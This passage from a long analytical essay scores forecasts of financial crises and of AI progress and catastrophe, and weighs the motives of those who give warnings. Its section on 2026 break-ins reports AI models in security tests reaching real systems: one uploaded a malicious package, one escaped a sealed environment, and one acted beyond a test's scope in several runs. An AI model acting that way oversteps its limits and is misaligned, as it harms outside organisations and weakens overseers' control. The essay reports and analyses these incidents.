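He has not always predicted trouble, though. By December 2012 he thought the risk of a Greek exit had fallen for the coming year, and in 2014 he was optimistic about the US economy. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 he dismissed fears of a recession, adapting Samuelson's joke to say that markets had predicted ten of the last three recessions. No recession followed within a year.

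Counting the hits and misses wouldn't give a fair score, because Keohane looked for misses and Roubini's supporters look for hits. The list of successes on Roubini's website, *Foresights*, includes his argument that Greece would stay in the euro. He may have argued this at a later stage of the Greek crisis, but the list leaves out what he said in 2012. A fair score would need every dated forecast he made.

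The record of Peter Schiff, an American stockbroker and commentator, is harder to check because his warnings were vaguer. Bezemer quotes him comparing the US economy to the Titanic in 2006 and saying in 2007 that "there will be an economic collapse". Neither quotation gives a date or defines a collapse, so the 2008 crisis could confirm them but no quiet year could have refuted them. Schiff blamed America's low savings and foreign debt, which is closer to Roubini's failed theory of 2005 than to his successful one of 2006. Schiff was still known for pessimism in 2014, when Roubini told a conference that "next to him you should call me Dr. Boom", according to Fortune (2014).

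### Warnings that named a mechanism

Some people who warned of a crisis said more about how it would happen than when. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole that the way financial firms paid their managers had made finance riskier. He said managers earned well by taking risks that brought small gains in most years and large losses in a few, and that they had reason to copy each other. He also doubted that banks had passed on as much risk as people thought, and said that lending between banks could freeze if they came to distrust each other. In October 2005 Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, said that new financial products spread risk and made the system more resilient. Lending between banks did freeze in August 2007, and the banks turned out to hold much of the risk they had supposedly sold.

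William White and Claudio Borio, economists at the BIS, had argued at the same conference in 2003 that low inflation doesn't guarantee a stable financial system. They thought booms in credit and asset prices could build up for years while inflation stayed low, and then end in a crisis. Borio had by then turned the idea into indicators with thresholds, which others could test on new data. The R-zone study later tested similar indicators in this way.

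None of the three gave a date, so they deserve no credit for timing. But unlike with a bare prediction of collapse, a listener could check part of their claims before anything went wrong, by asking what risks the banks still held or how fast credit was growing. A named mechanism can still be wrong. Roubini and Setser's 2005 warning described one in detail, but Setser admitted in *The end of Bretton Woods 2?*, a post written during the crisis, that it had not "played out" that way. The banks collapsed while foreign central banks were still lending, and interest rates on US government debt fell instead of rising.

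Bezemer tried to separate insight from luck by setting conditions for who counts as having foreseen 2008. Each person had to have publicly predicted a recession, not just a fall in house prices, explained their reasoning and how the two were linked, and given some timing. Twelve people passed, including Roubini, Schiff and the Yale economist Robert Shiller. Bezemer adds that lucky guessers should have little theory in common, whereas these twelve shared a concern with debt and the balance sheets of households and firms.

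His conditions exclude people who claimed afterwards to have known, but not people who also raised false alarms. He started from people who were right about 2008 and didn't count how often they, or others with the same theory, had predicted crises that never came. The timing condition is also loose. Kurt Richebächer, a newsletter writer on the list, wrote in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst in "the foreseeable future". A shared theory isn't strong evidence either, because people who read each other will share a theory whether or not it is true.

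### The forecasters who never warn

Most official and commercial forecasters have the opposite fault of warning too rarely, and it seldom harms their reputations. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a fall in a country's output over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12 percent. The table shows how often the average private forecast was for a fall in output, with rates calculated from the paper's counts.

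| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153) | Precision | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 0.21 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 0.17 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% | 0.04 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% | 0.04 |

In their April forecasts for the following year, the forecasters missed 97 percent of recessions. They still looked reliable, with a better noise-to-signal ratio than the best indicators of banking crises, because they almost never predicted a recession. The IMF did about as badly in its April forecasts, predicting 6 of the 153 recessions and giving 14 false alarms.

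Mother Jones cites 220 cases between 1999 and 2014 in which an economy grew in one year and shrank in the next, and the IMF had forecast none of these contractions the previous April. An and colleagues did find a few successes, probably because they also counted the second year of long slumps, which is easier to predict. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a separate count by the economist Brigden, who found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead. Around 2000, Prakash Loungani wrote that private forecasters' record of failure was "virtually unblemished".

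Part of the failure arises because a growth forecast is roughly an average of possible outcomes. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance that output falls by 2 percent and a 70 percent chance that it grows by 3 percent will forecast growth of 1.5 percent. With those two outcomes, the forecast turns negative only when the chance of recession passes 60 percent. A negative growth forecast is therefore a recession warning with a very high threshold, and under the cost-loss rule a government should often act long before then.

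Forecasters seem to miss recessions more because they lack knowledge than because they fear being wrong. An and colleagues found that forecasts for recession years started out almost the same as forecasts for other years, and began to differ only around the middle of the year before. They also suggest that a forecaster may lose more by being wrong than by not predicting a recession. But forecasters missed booms in much the same way, and they have little to lose by predicting a boom. They also revised their forecasts too slowly after bad news, catching up with events only as the recession year was ending.

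During the crisis, several officials said that almost no one had seen it coming. Glenn Stevens, governor of Australia's central bank, said, "I do not know anyone who predicted this course of events." Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary, said that few people, if any, had anticipated such a meltdown. Bezemer's twelve show that some people did warn, though hardly anyone foresaw how large the crisis would be. The fact that a particular person predicted a crisis doesn't establish that crises are predictable. The R-zone study is better evidence on that question because it also counts false alarms.

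Reassurances like Greenspan's deserve the same scoring as warnings. In February 2005 he told Congress that he didn't expect a collapsing housing bubble, a forecast that proved wrong.

### A warning nobody has scored yet

The Bank of England has warned since October 2025 that AI-related share prices could fall sharply, and in 2026 it turned to the borrowing behind them. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one area is becoming more likely to spread to others. The Bank estimates that the largest technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 percent of all bonds from financially strong companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Earlier in November, according to EconoTimes'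 *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, named investors overvaluing the returns, profits arriving late, and the public losing trust in AI as possible triggers.

The Bank's warning gives a mechanism but no event, date or probability, so no outcome would plainly refute it. To make it scorable, the Bank could, for example, give a 15 percent probability that within three years a fall of at least 30 percent in AI-related shares will lead to losses that force a large lender to seek help. We could then check whether the event happened and whether AI borrowing caused it. If shares crashed because of the energy shock from the conflict in the Middle East, and the AI lenders were fine, the Bank would have been right about the fall but wrong about its cause.

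The Bank reports that expectations about AI companies' earnings have swung repeatedly, but that stress has so far spread little between markets. This is only slight evidence against the claim that stress would spread, because the Bank is worried about a much larger shock.

The Bank also publishes such a report twice a year, and a report that listed no risks would be odd, so readers learn almost nothing from the presence of a warning. They can learn more from changes between reports. They would also learn more if every issue gave a probability for the same event, which would give the Bank a track record within a few years.

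### Scoring a repeat warner

A person's score should cover all of their dated forecasts, and someone other than the warner or a critic should compile the list. The list should include years in which the person said nothing, because silence before a crisis is a miss. An and colleagues could score the IMF so precisely because it has to publish a forecast for every country every year and can't choose which years are scored.

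The share of correct calls then has to beat the base rate. Recessions came in 12 percent of the years in their data, so someone who calls them at random will be right about 12 percent of the time. Ten calls are enough to tell whether a person does much better, because a guesser gets four or more of ten right only about 2 percent of the time. Roubini's 2006 forecast counts as only one call, although it was worth more than a bare "recession next year" because it also named the housing slump, the bad mortgages and the credit crunch.

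A warning also needs a time limit set in advance. If crises start in 4 percent of years, a guess that one will come within three years succeeds about 12 percent of the time, and a guess with a six-year limit succeeds about 22 percent of the time. A correct guess with the longer limit is therefore roughly half as strong as evidence of skill. Warners often extend the limit when the date passes. They can avoid this by saying at the outset how likely a crisis is by each of several dates. Setser made three such forecasts that anyone could check in a 2005 debate. He said that the collapse he and Roubini feared might come in 2006, was likely before 2008 and was almost certain before 2010.

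A warning should be scored on its stated cause as well as the event, because the cause determines how people prepare. In 2005, Roubini and Setser predicted a slump that arrived a little late, and a generous scorer might count the prediction as correct. But a government that believed them would have prepared for foreign central banks to stop lending and for interest rates to jump, and would have had no reason to examine its own banks' holdings.

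## The record of AI warnings and of AI reassurances

People who say that AI warners cry wolf make two claims. The first is that people feared every new technology and nothing came of it. The investor Sarah Guo argued this at a New York Times conference in December 2024, citing trains and electricity. The second is that AI warners made specific predictions of disaster that failed. At the same conference, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world did not end. Testing the first claim requires a record of what people feared and how it turned out, and testing the second requires the predictions and their dates.

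### Fears of earlier technologies

Victorian doctors wrote in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain, and railway by-laws put "insane persons" in a separate carriage. The doctors were wrong, but they feared violent passengers, not a global catastrophe. After a lineman named John Feeks died on the wires above a New York street in 1889, people rightly feared the overhead cables and demanded that the lighting companies bury them. In the same period Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, staged public electrocutions of animals to frighten people away from his rival's alternating current.

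In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. His qualification was a minor in physics, and specialists in every relevant branch of physics had checked the idea and agreed there was no danger. AI researchers have reached no such agreement, and some of the most cited among them warn of catastrophe.

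*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Lewis lists a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine, claims in the 1970s that the Earth could not support four billion people, and a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. The last example weakens his case, because a pandemic began within months. Lewis cites 7 million deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. He also accepts that one technology, nuclear weapons, did put humanity at risk.

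If Guo is right that people fear every new technology, public fear of AI is like the alarm of someone who warns of a crisis every year, and it is not evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe. It is much rarer for many of a technology's own leading researchers to warn that it could cause human extinction. The closest earlier case is nuclear weapons, and one case is too few to establish a track record for such warnings.

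### The search for a failed forecast

In early 2025, a writer who shares the AI safety movement's fears looked for failed predictions of AI catastrophe. The writer checked the examples critics had cited, then asked Twitter users for any specific prediction that events had refuted.

The accusers mostly cited calls for regulation, especially the open letter of March 2023 asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the same year, and an article by Yudkowsky in Time. None of the three gave a date for a catastrophe or said that existing models were about to cause one, so they were calls for precaution in the terms used earlier.

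OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, though people often describe the decision as a panic over the end of the world.

A better example is a 2023 proposal from The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, for strict rules on models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations. The nonprofit thought such models could threaten human survival if badly misaligned. Meta had already released one above the lower limit, Llama 2. The proposal was not a forecast, but we can treat its lower limit as an indicator. Many models have crossed 10^23 operations since then, and no catastrophe has followed. A limit that low would have put a heavy burden on harmless systems.

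Some groups did exaggerate. One reply accused the protest group StopAI of claiming that every model above 10^23 operations risked causing extinction, and of later deleting the claim. The writer could not confirm this but was not surprised. A researcher complained in the comments that a popular Twitter account had implied that a model tried to escape in the wild, when the behaviour had appeared only in an experiment. But nobody pointed to a forecast of an AI catastrophe by a date that had already passed.

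This is weak evidence that no such forecast exists. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers are on the same side of the argument. The writer also decided which replies counted. Still, the accusers had a strong incentive to name a failed forecast if they knew of one. The result suggests that such forecasts are rare among prominent warners, but it does not show that nobody made one.

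### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, collected Yudkowsky's early predictions to caution newcomers who were inclined to trust his near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it virtually certain that someone would deliberately misuse it, with human extinction the likely result. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither technology arrived by the dates he gave.

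In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with little computing power writing an AI that could then rewrite itself. He thought it plausible that economic output would rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. He gave no date, so the forecast is still open. But AI has since advanced through huge amounts of computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

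Like many AI warnings, the nanotechnology forecast combined a date for a capability with an argument that the capability would lead to extinction. The date was wrong, so nobody learned whether the argument was right.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and later explained that he had chosen the ones that came to mind first, as the beliefs that seemed to drive each stage of Yudkowsky's career. His list is therefore selective, like Keohane's list of Roubini's misses, and can't give a hit rate. One commenter replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with clean records have often made no big claims. Garfinkel answered that being original is different from giving reliable probabilities, which seems right. Yudkowsky's record is a reason to distrust his dates and percentages, but the mechanisms he describes still have to be judged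 on their merits.

### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Most AI forecasts that have come due concern capabilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the best-known and had graded five by September. It graded one as correct, a forecast that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It graded Geoffrey Hinton as wrong for advising in 2016 that we stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The other three misses were forecasts by company leaders for the end of 2025. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 percent of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce.

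One hit in five is a low rate, but the ledger is meant to collect the loudest predictions, and it counts a miss by a few months the same as a miss by decades. Infobae reported in October 2026, from a securities filing, that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90 percent of the company's own code in September. Amodei's predicted date was therefore about nine months too early for his own company, and may be too early by much more for the rest of the software industry. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to 18.

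The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 (48 percent) as correct. This rate is hard to interpret because the forecasters choose the questions and nobody has measured how often someone guessing would be right.

The scenario *AI 2027* is more useful because it made many predictions at once. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might develop until it far surpassed humans. They have since said that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

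Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on measurable items was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. A note added in July raised this to about 75 percent. The figure depends on how the items are combined, since averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent and counting each prediction separately gave 75 to 84 percent. The forecasters used the lower figure for their headline.

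The best model scored 74.5 percent on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, below the scenario's prediction of 85 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were within two months of each other, whereas the scenario had one company three to nine months ahead. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added that China had not merged its AI projects as predicted, that leading companies' security was worse than predicted, and that the group's biggest miss was its prediction for a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI.

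The forecasters made these assessments themselves, but they reported that their predictions were behind schedule despite having a reputation to protect. Outsiders can check the assessments using the *AI 2027 Tracker*, whose maintainer has no connection with the group. It lists evidence for and against each prediction and what would change its grade.

In November 2026 the same forecasters decided that they had been too cautious. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters' model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI that could replace all of a company's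 human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given such AI only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

One report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had moved the forecast by a year or more. The report's findings are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Changing a forecast after surprising evidence is good practice, but a date that moves this much should not carry much weight by itself.

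### Reassurances

Many claims that AI won't soon be able to do something have also proved wrong. In the forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. The tournament also asked about nearer events, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

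| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65. But a single wave of progress in language models produced all four, and treating them as one event lowers the factor to about 2.5. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple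 rule that extended the current trend.

Forecasters have since raised their expectations of AI progress, but not always by enough. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked another panel how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median answers were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

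The forecasting error was larger in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. He says AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had been more optimistic than most, but gave it only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

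Forecasters haven't underestimated AI on every measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that people in a forecasting survey for 2025 expected a higher score on the bug-fixing test than any model achieved. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Most of the underestimates concern performance on tasks that a computer can check.

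In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, an essay drafted in summer 2025, Marcus makes a forecast of his own. He wrote that language models miscounted letters, broke the rules of chess, reasoned and planned badly, and made things up, and that it "beggars belief" that all of these weaknesses would be solved in 24 to 36 months. We can check that forecast between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It may well prove right, because a single unsolved weakness is enough. Other remarks in the essay have aged badly. Marcus saw no evidence that AI could outcompete scientists except at menial work, and he could hardly find a domain in which language models acted without human help.

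### Has none of it been observed?

El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) makes a more systematic case for reassurance. He argues that warnings of catastrophe depend on AI that keeps improving itself, plans strategically on its own and becomes lethally and irreparably misaligned. Sixty years after the idea of an intelligence explosion appeared, he says, nobody had observed any of this. He describes progress as smooth and controlled by people at every step, with falling returns. By his figures, annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

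The shrinking gains on the MMLU benchmark are weak evidence that AI progress is slowing. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. A model that goes from 90 to 95 percent gains only five points but halves its errors.

The claim of smooth progress was out of date almost immediately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's estimate compares Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so the acceleration began about a month before El Louadi's paper. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the length of task a model completes half the time now doubles about every 3.6 months. That length has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

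The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2. El Louadi's description of the models as "narrow" is much less accurate than it was a year ago.

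His point about who controls the research has weakened but still partly holds. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, so it isn't the autonomous self-improvement he described. METR's latest tests also support the sceptics on one point. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

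El Louadi says that sixty years without these phenomena should make us more sceptical that a catastrophe will happen soon. But no computer could have shown any of them for nearly all of that time, so most of those years are very weak evidence. He also gives no date by which the phenomena should have appeared if the warnings were right, so his reassurance is as hard to refute as an undated warning.

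### Warnings and reassurances side by side

The table lists the main claims that have a date or a clear condition, and adds the 2023 pause letter because critics often cite it.

| Who and when | Claim | Kind | Due | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology able to destroy the planet | Capability, with catastrophe to follow | 2010 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His team's AI surpasses humans | Capability | 2020 | Failed |
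| Hinton, 2016 | AI outperforms radiologists | Capability | 2021 | Failed |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by July 2025 | Reassurance | 2025 | It happened |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Stop training the largest models for six months | Call for precaution | None | No forecast to score |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Capability | 2028–2043 | Open |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human | Capability | End of 2025 | Failed |
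| AI researchers' median, 2024 | Major open maths problem solved about 2054 | Reassurance | 2054 | Seems to have happened in September 2026 |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Capability | End of 2025 | Failed; true of Anthropic's own code in September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Human-level AI, most likely in 2027 | Capability | End of 2027 | Open; 70–90% of predicted pace in August |
| Marcus, summer 2025 | Listed weaknesses not all solved within 24–36 months | Reassurance | Mid-2028 | Open |
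| El Louadi, 2025 | No self-improving, strategic or lethally misaligned AI observed | Reassurance | None | Acceleration from AI research since observed |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone | Catastrophe | 2036 | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI able to replace a company's human researchers | Capability | End of 2027 | Open |

These claims are not a random sample, so counting the rows would not give a hit rate for either side. The failed warnings all predicted a capability too early, and the two reassurances about mathematics predicted one too late. Hubinger's is the only claim that puts a probability on the catastrophe itself, and the period it covers does not end for almost ten years.

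### The 2026 break-ins

In 2026 several companies found that their AI models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. People warning of AI catastrophe had long described AI escaping its makers' control, so the break-ins look like one of the precursors discussed earlier.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. A contractor had built hacking exercises and told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected the models to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

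An OpenAI model that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and the Indian Express in September.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had a similar incident. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a challenge in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

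Critics blame the companies for the break-in. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball also objects that when CNN asked Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee, how AI could cause extinction, Coxon answered by saying to think about this break-in.

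Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts part of the criticism. The company blames the break-ins on a failure of operational security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier reports but had not removed them before the break-ins, which gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that AI developers can't fix a fault the way engineers can.

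The break-ins count as a predicted precursor at least in part, because warners predicted the hacking ability. *AI 2027* said in April 2025 that training AI to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that prediction in February 2026, they thought it was unclear how well the models could hack on their own. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out one of the Anthropic break-ins the month before, but nobody had noticed it yet.

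The recklessness also fits the warnings, because warners have long said that an AI may pursue its goal past limits its makers took for granted. But the models had been told to break into computers, and someone who expects only clumsy software and careless companies would also have predicted some accidents like these. The institute's test is better evidence than the others because no configuration mistake was involved. But the model in that test was still pursuing its assigned target, so the result gives little support to the prediction that AI will secretly work towards goals of its own.

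The number of known break-ins depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but missed the one from January. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Three in 141,000 is a very low rate, whereas in the British test the model overstepped in 21 percent of runs. The two rates are not comparable, because the model may never have had a working connection in most of the 141,000 runs. To use such incidents as an indicator, we would need to know how often a model behaves this way when it has the opportunity. We would also need companies to keep searching, because a month with no reported break-ins may still have had some.

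### From capability to catastrophe

The tournament gives the most direct evidence on whether good short-run forecasters can also estimate the risk of extinction. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. This result is inconclusive for AI, because the accuracy scores combine AI questions with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. But it gives no reason to prefer the experts' estimate of 3 percent to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

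Simple arithmetic suggests why skill at forecasting AI progress may be separate from skill at forecasting AI catastrophe. The risk of an AI catastrophe this century is roughly the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause one, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. If a forecaster puts the first at 80 percent and the overall risk at 0.38 percent, the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI must be 0.475 percent. Even if the forecaster becomes certain that powerful AI is coming, the overall risk rises only to 0.475 percent. Faster progress could also make catastrophe more likely given powerful AI, by leaving less time to prepare, but the forecaster needs a separate argument for that.

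*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the claims in the same way, into observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes. It also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. The break-ins show that AI can enter other people's computers and will sometimes do so when it shouldn't. A warning of extinction also depends on the other steps that Davila Montenegro listed, such as the failure of the safeguards.

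Those steps depend heavily on governments, companies and the public, whose behavior warners have forecast least well. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote before *AI 2027*. It finds that the technical predictions held up, including chatbots that turn into agents, but that most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. *Situational Awareness, a two year scorecard* (2026) shows a similar gap in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and the rest as undecided. The wrong prediction, that freely available models would fall far behind, matters for the essay's argument about international competition.

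The writer who asked Twitter for failed forecasts also says it will be fair to conclude that the AI safety movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035. This commits the writer to a deadline, but it tests only the forecast of capability. If such AI appears by then and does no great harm, people will still disagree about whether the warnings were wrong or helped prevent harm.

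## Motives, insiders and evidence outsiders cannot see

Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe in advance, so listeners often judge the person giving the warning and ask what they gain from being believed. Many people who warn about AI work for the companies that build it, own shares in them or raise money to study the danger. Some of their evidence is secret.

A motive to warn makes a warning weaker evidence. Suppose a sincere insider would speak out in 60 percent of cases where the danger is real and in 20 percent of cases where it isn't. That insider's warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who warns in order to attract investors would do so either way, so their warning has a likelihood ratio of 1. A listener who thinks the warner is equally likely to be either should use

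$$\frac{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times1}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times1}\approx1.3$$

If the listener initially put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, the warning raises that estimate to 6.6 percent. The estimate would have risen to 13.6 percent if the listener had known the warner was sincere.

If a listener learns that the warner is only selling something, their estimate of the risk should return to 5 percent but go no lower. The likelihood ratio falls below 1 only if the warner speaks up more often when there is no danger, which is hard to believe of anyone. Critics who expose a motive therefore give a reason to ignore the warning, but they need a separate argument to show that the risk is small. The same goes for reassurances, since an investor who calls AI harmless may gain from a lack of regulation.

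### Cheap talk and reputation

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and the listener can't verify it. Cheap talk is still informative when both sides want the same thing. A passenger who shouts that the boat is leaking is usually worth believing, because they would drown too. AI researchers who warn of extinction would also die if it happened, but they may gain from being believed even when the danger is small.

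Reputation can keep speakers honest if listeners later find out whether they told the truth. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy of the person taking the advice. An enemy has reason to build trust by telling the truth while the stakes are small, then to lie when the stakes are large enough to be worth losing that trust. A perfect record on small matters is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks.

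Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque (1992) applied the idea to financial journalists, company insiders and market gurus in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*. In their model, the adviser's information is sometimes wrong, so investors can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. Suppose an honest guru is right 80 percent of the time and a manipulative one 50 percent. If investors are 90 percent sure that a guru is honest, one wrong call lowers their confidence only to 78 percent, so a manipulator can mislead them more than once.

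These results suggest that reputation gives people a much stronger incentive to be accurate when they forecast AI capabilities over the next year or two than when they forecast extinction. A false warning with a distant date may not hurt its author's reputation for decades.

### Signals that cost something

Listeners can also look at what a warner gives up or risks by giving the warning. A loss or risk is informative if a sincere person would accept it and an insincere person usually wouldn't.

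Short sellers are the standard case in finance. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Some publish reports accusing the company of fraud. They have an obvious motive to alarm people because they profit when the price falls, but they lose money if it rises, and the possible loss has no limit. A short seller who keeps a large position for a year after publishing must think the accusations will hold up.

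A short seller who closes the position within days may have believed only that the report would frighten people. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices typically fell after the attacks and then sharply recovered, and Mitts suspects manipulation. The attackers could drop a discredited name and start again under a new one. To judge a short seller, an investor therefore needs to know who the person is, how large the position is and how long they will hold it.

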